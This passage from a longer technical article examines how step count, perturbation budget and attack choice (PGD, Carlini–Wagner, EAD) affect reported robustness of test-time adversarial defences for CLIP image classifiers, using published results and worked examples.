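| 12 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.03 | 0.08 |

While $a$ is above 0.41, darkening either pixel lowers the score, so the attack darkens both, and averaging cannot undo that. Once $a$ reaches 0.4, brightening $b$ lowers the score a little further, so the attack brightens it. The last eight steps gain the attacker 0.01 against the undefended classifier, but against the defended one they reverse everything the first four steps gained. A 12-step test would therefore make the defence look perfect, even though a 4-step attack breaks it.

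### Results at 10 and 100 steps

Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP and several older defences with PGD-10 and PGD-100. At a budget of 4/255, they report average accuracies of 49.62% with 10 steps and 61.07% with 100 for AOM, 33.29% and 48.64% for MAC, and 46.85% and 58.02% for Defend-CLIP.

The 10-step figures average 12 datasets, while the 100-step figures average nine, leaving out EuroSAT, Caltech256 and Food101. Averaging the published 10-step results over the same nine datasets gives 50.90% for AOM, 33.18% for MAC and 47.96% for Defend-CLIP. The change of datasets therefore accounts for only about one percentage point of the rise for AOM and Defend-CLIP, and none of the rise for MAC. All three defences also did better against the 100-step attack on each of the nine datasets. The largest difference was for MAC on OxfordPets, where accuracy rose from 39.68% to 69.86%.

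The table gives averages over nine datasets at two budgets for all seven defences that Malik and colleagues tested at both step counts. SS-TPT is a prompt-tuning defence.

| Defence | 1/255, 10 steps | 1/255, 100 steps | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 58.12% | 58.99% | 60.28% | 63.67% |
| AOM | 57.07% | 57.60% | 50.90% | 61.07% |
| Defend-CLIP | 47.94% | 44.72% | 47.96% | 58.02% |
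| SS-TPT | 56.24% | 58.10% | 36.86% | 41.14% |
| MAC | 24.01% | 27.94% | 33.18% | 48.64% |
| DOC | 44.30% | 43.14% | 33.13% | 43.02% |
| TTC | 31.94% | 31.45% | 23.35% | 31.33% |

At 4/255, every defence did better against 100 steps than against 10. At 1/255, most of the differences were small, and Defend-CLIP, DOC and TTC did worse against 100 steps.

The step count also affects comparisons between defences. At 4/255, ReACT-CLIP's lead over AOM was 9.4 points with 10 steps and 2.6 points with 100. SS-TPT ranked fourth with 10 steps and sixth with 100.

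Ten steps had left undefended CLIP with almost no accuracy at this budget, so the other 90 could do little except raise the loss on images it already misclassified.

Malik and colleagues don't give their step size, so the two attacks may have differed in step size as well as in the number of steps. If the step size was the same, the longer run had more time to move values back and forth within the budget. If the longer run used smaller steps, it could also have settled closer to a local maximum of the loss. We can't separate the effect of more steps from that of smaller ones using these results.

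### A falling and rising curve with smoothing

Older defences show a similar pattern. *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (Tang, Fan and Yezzi, 2019) tracked accuracy from 1 to 100 PGD iterations instead of comparing two step counts. The attacks targeted ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier, using the 39,156 validation images that it classified correctly. The four defences smoothed images with a mean filter, a bilateral filter, anisotropic diffusion or modified curvature motion. The last three are designed to preserve edges.

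Tang and colleagues chose the smoothing strength that worked best against 20-iteration attacks, then kept it fixed while they varied the number of iterations. As the number of iterations grew, accuracy without a defence fell until it settled at a low level, while accuracy with smoothing fell at first and then recovered.

They also varied the smoothing while keeping the attack fixed, and found the opposite shape: accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. They picture the attack as moving the image away from the original and the smoothing as moving it back, sometimes not far enough and sometimes too far. This depends on attacked images being noisier than clean ones, which they think may not be true for more advanced attacks.

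The experiment has some weaknesses. At 50 iterations, Tang and colleagues switched to a subset of 5,000 images to save time, which produced a visible bump in the curves. Part of the apparent recovery could come from this change of images. The choice of images can matter a lot, since they were able to pick subsets of more than 10,000 images on which a chosen filter scored 100%. They also stored the PGD images as JPEGs, so every image had gone through a mild input transformation before the smoothing.

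### Overfitting to the undefended model

A long attack may fit the undefended model too closely, which would explain the higher accuracy at 100 steps. Later steps may exploit fine details of the loss surface that exist only for the exact model and pixel values. Noise or blur would then remove much of their effect.

In a related result, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in 2016 that multi-step attacks transferred between ImageNet classifiers somewhat less well than single-step attacks. This is only loosely comparable to attacking a test-time defence, because the defended model contains the network that the attacker used, whereas a transferred attack has to fool a network with different weights.

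The best evidence for overfitting comes from AOM, whose accuracy at 4/255 was 10.2 points higher against 100 steps. AOM has no gate and applies the same noise strength and $\alpha$ to every image, so the attacked images themselves must have become easier to correct. AOM was also more accurate on images from the 100-step attack than on clean images, for which it scored 51.86%. Its correction spoils many clean images but works against the displacement that the attack caused.

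The results at 8/255 count against another explanation, that a longer attack pushes the features further, so that a correction too strong for the 10-step images suits the 100-step ones. AOM's fixed correction is already too weak for most images at that budget, so a larger displacement should have lowered its accuracy. Instead, its average accuracy across the nine datasets rose from 28.64% to 46.73%. At 16/255, though, the average fell slightly, from 14.23% to 12.63%, so overfitting does not explain the results at every budget. A fixed step size could explain this drop, because ten steps of 1/255 would use only part of the 16/255 budget.

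Other experiments confirm that images from long attacks can be fragile. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues made PGD-100 images at 4/255 for a larger version of CLIP, which lowered its average accuracy on eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to each image brought accuracy back to 60.5%, but noise of 4/255, the same size as the attack, gave no effective protection. Without matching results for shorter attacks, these experiments cannot show that images from long attacks are more fragile.

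### Detection by a gate

A longer attack could also leave a clearer trace for a gate to detect. ReACT-CLIP and Defend-CLIP both use $r$, the relative increase in feature movement when the noise strength rises from 0.02 to 0.05. If the features move by $d_{\text{low}}$ at the lower strength and $d_{\text{high}}$ at the higher one, then $r=d_{\text{high}}/d_{\text{low}}-1$. Malik and colleagues found somewhat larger values of $r$ under PGD-100 than under PGD-10 at the same budget. ReACT-CLIP calculates its noise strength from $r$, so its corrections were also stronger. They saw the same shift with two other formulas for converting $r$ into a noise strength. They conclude that $r$ reflects the attack's actual strength, not just its nominal budget.

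A small change in how far weak noise moves the features can produce this effect. If weak noise moves an image's features by 0.20 and stronger noise moves them by 0.30, then $r$ is 0.5 and ReACT-CLIP uses a noise strength of 0.051. If a longer attack reduces the first distance to 0.15 and leaves the second unchanged, $r$ doubles to 1.0 and the noise strength rises to 0.072.

However, better detection cannot explain the results at 4/255. AOM has no gate and gained 10.2 points, while Defend-CLIP, which applies the same correction behind a gate, gained 10.1. Defend-CLIP's gate also had almost no room to improve, since a gate based on $r$ alone already flagged 99.87% of the PGD-10 images at this budget.

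At 1/255, moving from PGD-10 to PGD-100 lowered Defend-CLIP's accuracy on all nine datasets but slightly raised AOM's on all nine. On CIFAR-10, Defend-CLIP fell from 49.05% to 41.43%, while AOM rose from 72.66% to 73.65%. Malik and colleagues ran AOM by switching off the gate in Defend-CLIP's code, so the gate is the likely cause of the difference. It flagged only 85.15% of PGD-10 images at this budget, averaged over 12 datasets, and it probably missed more of the PGD-100 images. They publish detection rates only for PGD-10, so this is an inference from the accuracies.

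### False stability

A third explanation starts from false stability, the unusually small response to weak noise on which TTC's gate relies. Xing and colleagues measure the response with

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},\qquad n_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon_{\text{random}},\epsilon_{\text{random}})$$

and TTC treats an image as falsely stable if $\tau$ is below 0.2. They chose this threshold from clean images alone, so it does not depend on the number of steps in any particular attack.

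Xing and colleagues measured $\tau$ on 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack at 1/255. With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, $\tau$ was lower for the attacked images. With much stronger noise, $\tau$ rose disproportionately for the attacked images and more steadily for the clean ones.

In their theoretical explanation, Xing and colleagues approximate the effect of weak noise on the features as $f(x+n)-f(x)\approx J(x)n$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how each feature responds to each pixel value. PGD moves the image in directions that strongly affect both the features and the loss. Random noise has only a tiny component in any such direction, so they argue that it should barely change the features of an attacked image.

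This argument is incomplete. An image with 150,528 values has so many directions that random noise typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any one of them. This is equally true for a clean image, so it does not explain why the attacked image should move less. The measurements are better evidence for false stability than the derivation.

False stability could make a longer attack easier for TTC to detect, if further steps move the image deeper into a region where weak noise has little effect. The larger values of $r$ under PGD-100 are consistent with this, because $r$ rises when $d_{\text{low}}$ falls. But $r$ would also rise if stronger noise moved the features further, and the published comparison does not show which of the two distances changed more.

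In TTC's own results, accuracy rose by 8.0 points at 4/255 and fell by 0.5 at 1/255, but either the gate or the counterattack could be responsible. Running TTC at both step counts with the gate switched off would separate their effects. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues switched the gate off for PGD-100 images at 4/255, and accuracy on attacked images rose only from 69.7% to 70.9%. The gate therefore reduced TTC's accuracy only slightly against these attacks on that version of CLIP, but they did not repeat the comparison with 10 steps.

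The reversal under strong noise may link false stability to overfitting. AOM and Defend-CLIP build their anchors with noise of strength about 25/255, well above the weak noise in TTC's test. Noise this strong moves the features of attacked images closer to those of clean images with the same noise. An image can therefore appear stable in TTC's test and still be easy for AOM to correct.

This behaviour depends on the model. Malik and colleagues found almost no difference between clean and attacked images in FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. An experimenter who puts a defence in front of such a model should measure the effect of step count again.

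### Measuring the whole curve

Since the best step count for the attacker is hard to predict, the experimenter should measure several:

1. Fix the budget, the step size and the random start, for example with $\alpha=\epsilon/4$.
2. Run PGD for 100 steps. After steps 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, save the highest-loss image found so far.
3. Record the undefended model's accuracy and average loss on each of the six sets of images.
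4. Run the defence on all six sets. If it has a gate, record the share of images that it flags, then run the defence again with the gate always open.
5. Report the defended accuracy at every step count, together with the share of images that the defence classified correctly at all six.

Saving the intermediate images adds little computation to the attack. One 100-step run needs 100 gradient computations per image, compared with 186 for six separate runs. This works for PGD with a fixed step size, but APGD's schedule depends on the planned length of the run, so each step count needs its own run. The experimenter should also check how far the attack could have moved the early images. With $\alpha=\epsilon/4$, a single step can move an image only a quarter of the budget from the original, so high accuracy after one step may only reflect the small perturbation. A separate one-step attack with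 $\alpha=\epsilon$, starting from the natural image, removes this limitation.

For $N$ images, with $\hat h$ for the defended classifier and $x_i^{(k)}$ for the image saved after $k$ steps, the per-image worst case is

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k\mathbf{1}\big[\hat h(x_i^{(k)})=y_i\big]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the defence classifies the image correctly at every saved step count and 0 otherwise. The result can be much lower than the lowest point on the curve, because different images may fail at different step counts. For AOM at 4/255, the published accuracies for each dataset imply only that the share of images classified correctly at both 10 and 100 steps is between 29% and 51%, and finding the actual figure requires the results for individual images.

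The worst case describes a somewhat stronger attacker than the usual oblivious one. An attacker who does not know of the defence cannot tell which of the six images will get past it, but could submit all of them. The individual points on the curve are more appropriate for an attacker with only one attempt.

Random defences need an extra check, because several attempts give them more chances to fail. If a defence classifies an image correctly 90% of the time regardless of the step count, and its errors are independent, it will be right on all six versions only 53% of the time. The experimenter can estimate this effect by running the defence six times on the images from a single step count and counting an image as correct only if all six runs are right. Varying the number of steps helped the attacker only if accuracy across the six step counts is lower than this estimate.

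## Choosing the perturbation budget

A robust accuracy means little without the attacker's budget, $\epsilon$. Researchers use several budgets, and the ranking of the defences depends on which one is used. Some defences score higher against larger perturbations than against smaller ones, so these scores cannot reflect their true robustness.

### Where the usual budgets come from

The usual $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Madry and colleagues trained and tested classifiers with it in 2017, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, adopted it. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. Papers on zero-shot CLIP often use 1/255. Xing and colleagues used 1/255, following two earlier papers on adversarial finetuning, and added 4/255 as a high budget. Their results suggest a practical reason for the smaller budget, since at 4/255 no finetuned model they tested had an average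 robust accuracy above 10.70%, which leaves little room for ranking the models.

Guo and colleagues measured attack strength differently. Their normalised $L_2$-dissimilarity divides the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averages the result over $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_n-x'_n\|_2}{\|x_n\|_2}$$

Their tables compare defences at a dissimilarity of 0.06. To translate this into an $L_\infty$ budget, suppose that the attack changes every pixel value in an image by the same amount $\epsilon$, and let $b$ be the root mean square of the pixel values. The dissimilarity for that image is then $\epsilon/b$. A dissimilarity of 0.06 therefore corresponds to a change of about 7.7/255 when $b=0.5$, and 3.8/255 in a darker image with $b=0.25$. An attack that alters only 1% of the values can change each of them ten times as much for the same dissimilarity.

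Guo and colleagues give one conversion themselves, equating $\epsilon=0.03$ with a dissimilarity of 0.075 for a picture attacked with an iterative gradient-sign method. That would fit $b=0.4$ if no pixel value had moved by more than 0.03. But the update they print adds $\epsilon$ at every step and has no projection, so some values could have moved much further.

The measure is also an average over images, so one image may have changed far more than another at the same reported strength, whereas a budget limits the change to each image. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Guo and colleagues reached higher strengths by multiplying a finished perturbation by a constant. This makes the perturbation larger without searching for the most damaging image at the new size.

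In general, for a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The perturbations allowed by an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ therefore include all those allowed by an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, and all fall within an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon\sqrt n$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $\sqrt n$ is about 388, so robustness at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lies somewhere between robustness at $L_2$ budgets of 0.016 and 6.1. This range is far too wide to convert results from one norm to the other.

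### The same defences at six budgets

Results at different budgets are not comparable, even under the same norm. Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP and its competitors with PGD-10 at six $L_\infty$ budgets. The table gives averages over 12 datasets. PMG-AFT is an adversarially finetuned version of CLIP, and the other rows show test-time defences.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
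|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% | 58.64% | 58.89% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% | 7.28% | 4.77% |
| SS-TPT | 63.27% | 55.19% | 36.66% | 24.22% | 13.10% | 7.21% | 4.56% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% | 6.43% | 3.21% |
| DOC | 62.87% | 43.65% | 32.44% | 9.77% | 2.08% | 3.01% | 0.10% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% | 4.74% | 0.90% |
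| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% | 3.21% | 0.20% |
| PMG-AFT | 45.66% | 30.67% | 5.63% | 0.47% | 0.13% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

PMG-AFT beats MAC by 7 points at 1/255 but trails it by almost 28 at 4/255. SS-TPT and AOM are less than a point apart at 1/255 and at 16/255, but 13 points apart at 4/255. If a paper tests only one budget, the choice of budget can therefore determine which of two defences looks better.

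### Why accuracy falls as the budget grows

AOM loses more than 40 points between 1/255 and 16/255. Its correction doesn't grow with the size of the attack, so a strong attack moves the image's features further than the correction can bring them back. Malik and colleagues varied the noise strength at four budgets and found that no single strength suited them all, because stronger attacks needed more noise and more noise lowered clean accuracy.

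Defend-CLIP loses accuracy at 8/255 and 16/255 because it corrects the attacks too weakly, not because it fails to detect them. Its gate flags 99.99% of the attacked images at 8/255 and all of them at 16/255, yet the defence's accuracy drops to 28.14% and 10.64% respectively.

ReACT-CLIP stays near 60% because it corrects more strongly, both by choosing the noise strength for each image and by using $\alpha=2.0$ where AOM and Defend-CLIP use 1.2. At 16/255, it gains 49.86 points over Defend-CLIP's configuration. Malik and colleagues credit this gain to the choice of noise strength, but Defend-CLIP's configuration also has the lower $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1.2$, ReACT-CLIP scored 40.2% at 16/255, so about 30 points of the gain come from choosing the noise strength and about 20 from the larger $\alpha$.

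### Why accuracy sometimes rises

ReACT-CLIP and MAC are both more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255, MAC by almost 10 points. Malik and colleagues attribute ReACT-CLIP's improvement to its gate. A perturbation of 1/255 often fools CLIP but leaves only a faint trace, so the gate treats some attacked images as clean and does not correct them. It flags 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.76% at 4/255.

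That difference is large enough to account for the rise. Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP classifies correctly, about two thirds of the total, so the additional misses at 1/255 could cost up to about 4.3 points. The actual difference in accuracy is 2.6 points. It also shrinks when the gate flags images more readily:

| Gate threshold | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | Rise from 1/255 to 4/255 |
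|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66.15% | 55.27% | 60.58% | 5.31 points |
| 0.8 | 65.89% | 57.02% | 60.83% | 3.81 points |
| 0.7 (the published setting) | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 2.57 points |
| 0.6 | 64.54% | 59.62% | 61.29% | 1.67 points |

Something similar probably happens in MAC, though Malik and colleagues publish no detection rates for it. MAC's clean accuracy is within half a point of undefended CLIP's, so it evidently does little harm to clean images. If it also does little to weakly attacked images, many of them will stay misclassified.

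Overcorrection is another cause. A correction that suits a moderate attack can push the features of a weakly attacked image past the right class and into another. AOM has no gate, yet its accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, rises from 15.39% at 1/255 to 22.36% at 4/255. Its accuracy also rises slightly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### The consistency rule

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can still change each pixel by only 1/255 if the smaller change does more damage to the defended model. True robustness therefore cannot improve as the budget grows.

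To write this down, let $B_\epsilon(x)$ be the set of images within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and let $\hat h$ be the defended classifier. Its robust accuracy against the best possible attack is

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x')=y_i\big]$$

If $\epsilon_j\le\epsilon_k$, then $B_{\epsilon_j}(x)$ lies inside $B_{\epsilon_k}(x)$. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so $R(\epsilon_k)\le R(\epsilon_j)$. An experiment at $\epsilon_j$ tries only some of the permitted images, so its measured accuracy $A(\epsilon_j)$ is at least $R(\epsilon_j)$. Together these give

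$$R(\epsilon_k)\le\min_{j\le k}A(\epsilon_j)$$

The right-hand side is the running minimum, the lowest accuracy measured at that budget or any smaller one. A robustness curve should show this minimum wherever the measured accuracy rises with the budget. The minimum should include the clean accuracy, which is the result for a budget of zero. This limits AOM's accuracy to 50.60% at 1/255.

At 4/255, MAC's running minimum is 23.72%, compared with the published 33.29%. In the published figures, MAC is 10 points ahead of TTC and slightly ahead of DOC. After the correction, MAC is level with TTC and almost 9 points behind DOC.

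Taking the per-image worst case over budgets, as for step counts, gives a tighter bound. An image then counts as correct at a given budget only if the defence classifies it correctly at that budget and at every smaller one tested. Suppose a defence fails on images 1 to 4 out of ten at 1/255 and on images 4 to 6 at 4/255. Its accuracy is 60% at 1/255 and 70% at 4/255, so the running minimum at 4/255 is 60%. But the attacker can break six of the ten images by choosing the right budget for each, so the per-image worst case is 40%.

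Papers rarely publish the result for each image. Taking the lowest figure for each dataset before averaging is a partial substitute:

| Defence and budget | Reported | Running minimum | Minimum for each dataset, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC at 4/255 | 33.29% | 23.72% | 23.42% |
| MAC at 8/255 | 18.98% | 18.98% | 17.36% |
| ReACT-CLIP at 16/255 | 59.83% | 58.47% | 57.66% |

The second row shows why the overall average isn't enough. MAC's average is lower at 8/255 than at any smaller budget tested, but its accuracy on Food101 is higher at 8/255 (30.41%) than at 1/255 (16.96%). ReACT-CLIP loses just over two points at 16/255, mostly because of EuroSAT, where its accuracy rises from 25.95% at 1/255 to 40.54% at 16/255. The true per-image figures could be much lower. For MAC at 4/255, the published accuracies on each dataset are consistent with a per-image figure anywhere from about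 3% to 23%.

The rule also applies when the attacks differ, provided that the images, the norm and the defence's settings are the same. On the nine datasets that Malik and colleagues used for PGD-100, MAC scored 48.64% against 100 steps at 4/255 but 24.01% against 10 steps at 1/255. Its robustness at 4/255 is therefore at most 24.01%. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas), which introduced Defend-CLIP, reports 77.77% on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 at 4/255 and 46.31% against PGD-100 at 1/255. The first figure therefore overstates Defend-CLIP's robustness at 4/255 by at least 31 points.

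An oblivious attacker doesn't know that a smaller perturbation would work better, but has good reasons to choose one anyway. A change of 1/255 is harder to notice, and it already fools undefended CLIP almost every time. An attacker with several attempts can also try several budgets. For random defences, the per-image worst case over budgets needs the same control for chance errors as the worst case over step counts.

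A rise in a defence's accuracy at a larger perturbation budget proves that the attack missed perturbations that would have succeeded, but it doesn't by itself show that the scoring is wrong. Malik and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of faulty scoring, and state that a defence cannot become more accurate as the attack grows stronger. That is true for the best possible attack, but PGD on the undefended model is not the best attack on a defended one. ReACT-CLIP's own accuracy rises between 1/255 and 4/255 under scoring that they consider sound.

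### Tuning the defence to the tested budget

The running minimum assumes that the defence is the same at every budget, which is not always so. Xing and colleagues gave TTC two counterattack steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255. Their main tables report these averages over 16 datasets:

| Counterattack steps | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.75% | 39.17% | – |
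| 5 | 55.99% | – | 20.63% |

The two rows describe different defences, and a user has to choose one before any image arrives, without knowing whether someone has attacked the image or how strongly. The user therefore can't get both the clean accuracy of the first row and the 4/255 result of the second. On some datasets the difference in clean accuracy is large. Brahma and Biswas list TTC's clean accuracy on OxfordPets as 83.35% in its 1/255 configuration and 64.70% in its 4/255 configuration.

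Xing and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were enough on most datasets against attacks at 1/255, and that further steps eventually lowered accuracy. Defending against attacks at 4/255 took more steps. When the attack strength is unknown, they recommend no more than three steps, so their result at 4/255 uses more than they would recommend to most users.

Choosing the settings separately for each budget can only raise the reported figures. If $A_s(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy with settings $s$ at budget $\epsilon$, the reported figure at each budget becomes $\max_s A_s(\epsilon)$, which is at least as high as the accuracy with any fixed settings. For ReACT-CLIP's gate, choosing the best of the four thresholds in the table above for each column would give 66.15% on clean images and 59.62% at 1/255. But the threshold that gives 66.15% on clean images scores only 55.27% at 1/255, and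 the one that gives 59.62% at 1/255 scores 64.54% on clean images.

Work on adversarial finetuning handles this better. Xing and colleagues label the versions of TeCoA finetuned at 1/255 and 4/255 as separate models and report clean accuracy for each. The 4/255 version is more accurate under attack at 4/255 (10.03% against 6.51%) but less accurate on clean images (35.57% against 40.25%). The two versions of TTC should have separate names for the same reason.

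### Defences that adjust themselves

Brahma and Biswas call TTC's five-step setting "often unrealistic" because the user does not know the attack strength. They keep Defend-CLIP's settings the same at both budgets. At 4/255, Defend-CLIP averaged 48.73% over 15 datasets, compared with 21.45% for TTC with five steps, even though TTC's settings were chosen for that budget.

Deng and colleagues designed FPT-Noise to avoid adjusting the steps by hand. It computes a starting noise strength from the image's features and multiplies it by a factor $k$. To find $k$, it adds noise of 4/255 and then of 32/255, measures how much further the stronger noise moves the features, and divides the difference by the features' length. With $\tau$ for the result,

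$$k=\exp(\tau-0.32),\qquad 1\le k\le 6$$

The defence does not increase the starting noise for an image with $\tau$ at or below 0.32, and about doubles it for one with $\tau=1$. It then optimises the noise as a counterattack. It applies the counterattack in full if $\tau$ is above 0.32, or if the counterattack has lengthened the feature vector by more than 12.5%, a sign that the image was attacked. Otherwise it scales the counterattack down. Finally, it combines predictions from flipped and cropped copies.

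Deng and colleagues used two counterattack steps at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but gave TTC five steps at 4/255. Using the same number of steps at every budget is the right way to run a sweep, because the defence receives only the image, not the budget. They plot the results without giving exact figures, which makes the running minimum hard to calculate.

ReACT-CLIP also keeps its settings fixed, but Malik and colleagues calibrated its noise strength on PGD-10 images at four of the six budgets they tested, from 1/255 to 16/255. Those images came from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, but this overlap matters little. Excluding Caltech256 reduces ReACT-CLIP's lead over AOM from 11.42 to 11.37 points at 4/255 and from 46.50 to 45.35 points at 16/255. ReACT-CLIP also does well at 24/255 and 32/255, outside the calibration range. Those results would mean less if a fixed step size had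 kept the attacks from using the full budget, but the other defences keep losing accuracy up to 32/255, so the attacks apparently did grow stronger.

The comparison with AOM and Defend-CLIP is less fair. Malik and colleagues say Defend-CLIP's configuration was tuned for 1/255 and 4/255, and AOM runs with the same noise strength and $\alpha$. ReACT-CLIP's calibration went up to 16/255, and the published sweeps of its gate threshold and $\alpha$ use the 12 test datasets at the same four budgets. Some of ReACT-CLIP's 46.50-point lead at 16/255 therefore reflects the different budgets used to tune each defence. A fairer test would choose a single noise strength and a single $\alpha$ for AOM using the same Caltech256 images and four budgets, then compare AOM with ReACT-CLIP again.

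### Fixing the defence before the sweep

Guo and colleagues had already followed the basic procedure in 2017. They kept the settings of every transformation fixed throughout their experiments and plotted accuracy against attack strength. For a CLIP defence, the same approach takes five steps:

1. Choose all of the defence's settings, including any gate threshold, on datasets that will not appear in the test. Record the attacks and budgets used for this.
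2. Freeze the settings and measure clean accuracy.
3. Attack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, with a step size that grows with the budget. At least one budget should lie above the tuning range and one between the budgets used for tuning.
4. At each budget, record the accuracy and the share of attacked images that the gate flags.
5. Report the measured curve, its running minimum and the per-image worst case.

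Testing small budgets is as important as testing large ones, because a gate is most likely to miss an attack when the budget is small. A defence tuned at 4/255 and tested only at 4/255 and above could have a serious weakness at 1/255 that would not appear on the curve.

At the other end, a very large budget no longer limits the attacker to subtle changes. Brahma and Biswas point out that a large enough perturbation can leave an image with little resemblance to the original. Every pixel value lies within 128/255 of mid-grey, so an attacker with that budget can replace any picture with a plain grey square. No classifier can then beat guessing, which is right 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing at high distortion. If a defence still scores 60% against PGD at 128/255, the experimenter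 can submit the grey square instead, which requires no knowledge of the defence.

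## Trying other attacks that need no knowledge of the defence

An attacker who does not know of the defence can still choose among many attacks on the undefended model. PGD with cross-entropy is the usual choice, but other attacks change the image in different ways, and a defence may undo some of these changes far more easily than others. When Kim and Um tested TTC, its average accuracy was 5.1% under one attack and 42.3% under another, although neither attack used knowledge of TTC.

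### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

PGD looks for the most damaging image within a fixed budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. With $z_i$ for the classifier's score for class $i$ and $y$ for the true class, the untargeted version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big\{z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\ne y}z_j(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

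The first term penalises large changes. The second rewards putting a wrong class ahead of the true one, up to a lead of $\kappa$, called the confidence. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two.

With $\kappa=0$, the attack is rewarded for raising a wrong class's score only until it equals the correct class's score. After that, the attack only minimises the size of the change, so the image ends up right at the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. A slight blur or a little noise can then restore the correct class. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the image further past the boundary but requires a larger change.

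The two-pixel classifier with the score $3a-2b-0.42$ shows both effects. The attack starts from (0.5, 0.5), and the defence again averages the pixels.

| κ | Attacked image | $L_2$ distance | Score without the defence | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.482, 0.512) | 0.022 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 1 | (0.251, 0.666) | 0.300 | −1 | 0.038 |
| 2.05 | (0.008, 0.828) | 0.591 | −2.05 | −0.002 |

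PGD could not defeat the averaging because it moved both pixels by the same amount. C&W changes $a$ by more than $b$, so the average gets slightly darker as $\kappa$ grows, and the attack eventually succeeds. It needs a larger perturbation than necessary, since an attacker who knew of the averaging would need an $L_2$ distance of only about 0.113.

Early work on feature squeezing shows how much $\kappa$ can matter. The defence classifies an image twice, once as it is and once after "squeezing" it by reducing the colour depth or smoothing it, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ too much. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the designers had also found that squeezing restored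 the right label for 84% to 100% of the images from two other attacks.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, kept the attack on the undefended model and simply raised $\kappa$. They started at 10, the value in the original feature-squeezing experiments. Their results for untargeted C&W on CIFAR-10 were:

| κ | Attacks that got past the detector | Average $L_2$ distance | Average largest pixel change |
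|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 8/255 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 19/255 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 33/255 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 62/255 |

The test used only 100 images, but the trend is clear. The drawback is that the perturbations at $\kappa=70$ were about ten times as long as those at $\kappa=10$. Sharma and Chen also ran I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without a random start. It got past the detector every time, with the largest change to any pixel averaging about 18/255, while C&W succeeded 78% of the time with changes of a similar size. I-FGSM changes most pixels by most of the permitted amount, so it goes well past the boundary without needing a setting like $\kappa$.

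A higher $\kappa$ doesn't always help the attacker. MagNet, the autoencoder defence, has a detector that rejects unusual images, and it catches more adversarial images as the attack gets stronger. Lu and colleagues tested C&W against MagNet in the oblivious setting with $\kappa$ up to 40 on MNIST and up to 100 on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded most often at $\kappa = 15$ on MNIST (10%) and $\kappa = 20$ on CIFAR-10 (52%). On MNIST, MagNet was weakest when $\kappa$ was between 10 and 20, where the autoencoder had begun to fail and the detector was not yet effective.

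Lu and colleagues did much better with EAD, an attack that adds a penalty on the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At each step, EAD resets any pixel whose change is below a threshold and shrinks the other changes, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. Its best success rates were about 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Part of the advantage may come from larger perturbations, because the average $L_2$ distance of those attacks was nearly twice that of C&W on MNIST and over six times as large as C&W's on CIFAR-10. Still, EAD broke MagNet without any knowledge of the defence, a setting in which MagNet had looked strong.

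The same $\kappa$ also means different things for different models, because their scores have different scales. CLIP divides each cosine by a temperature of about 0.01, so $\kappa=10$ requires a lead of 0.1 in cosine. If the attack code leaves out the temperature, the same setting requires a lead of 10, which is impossible because two cosines can differ by at most 2.

### Two attacks called "CW"

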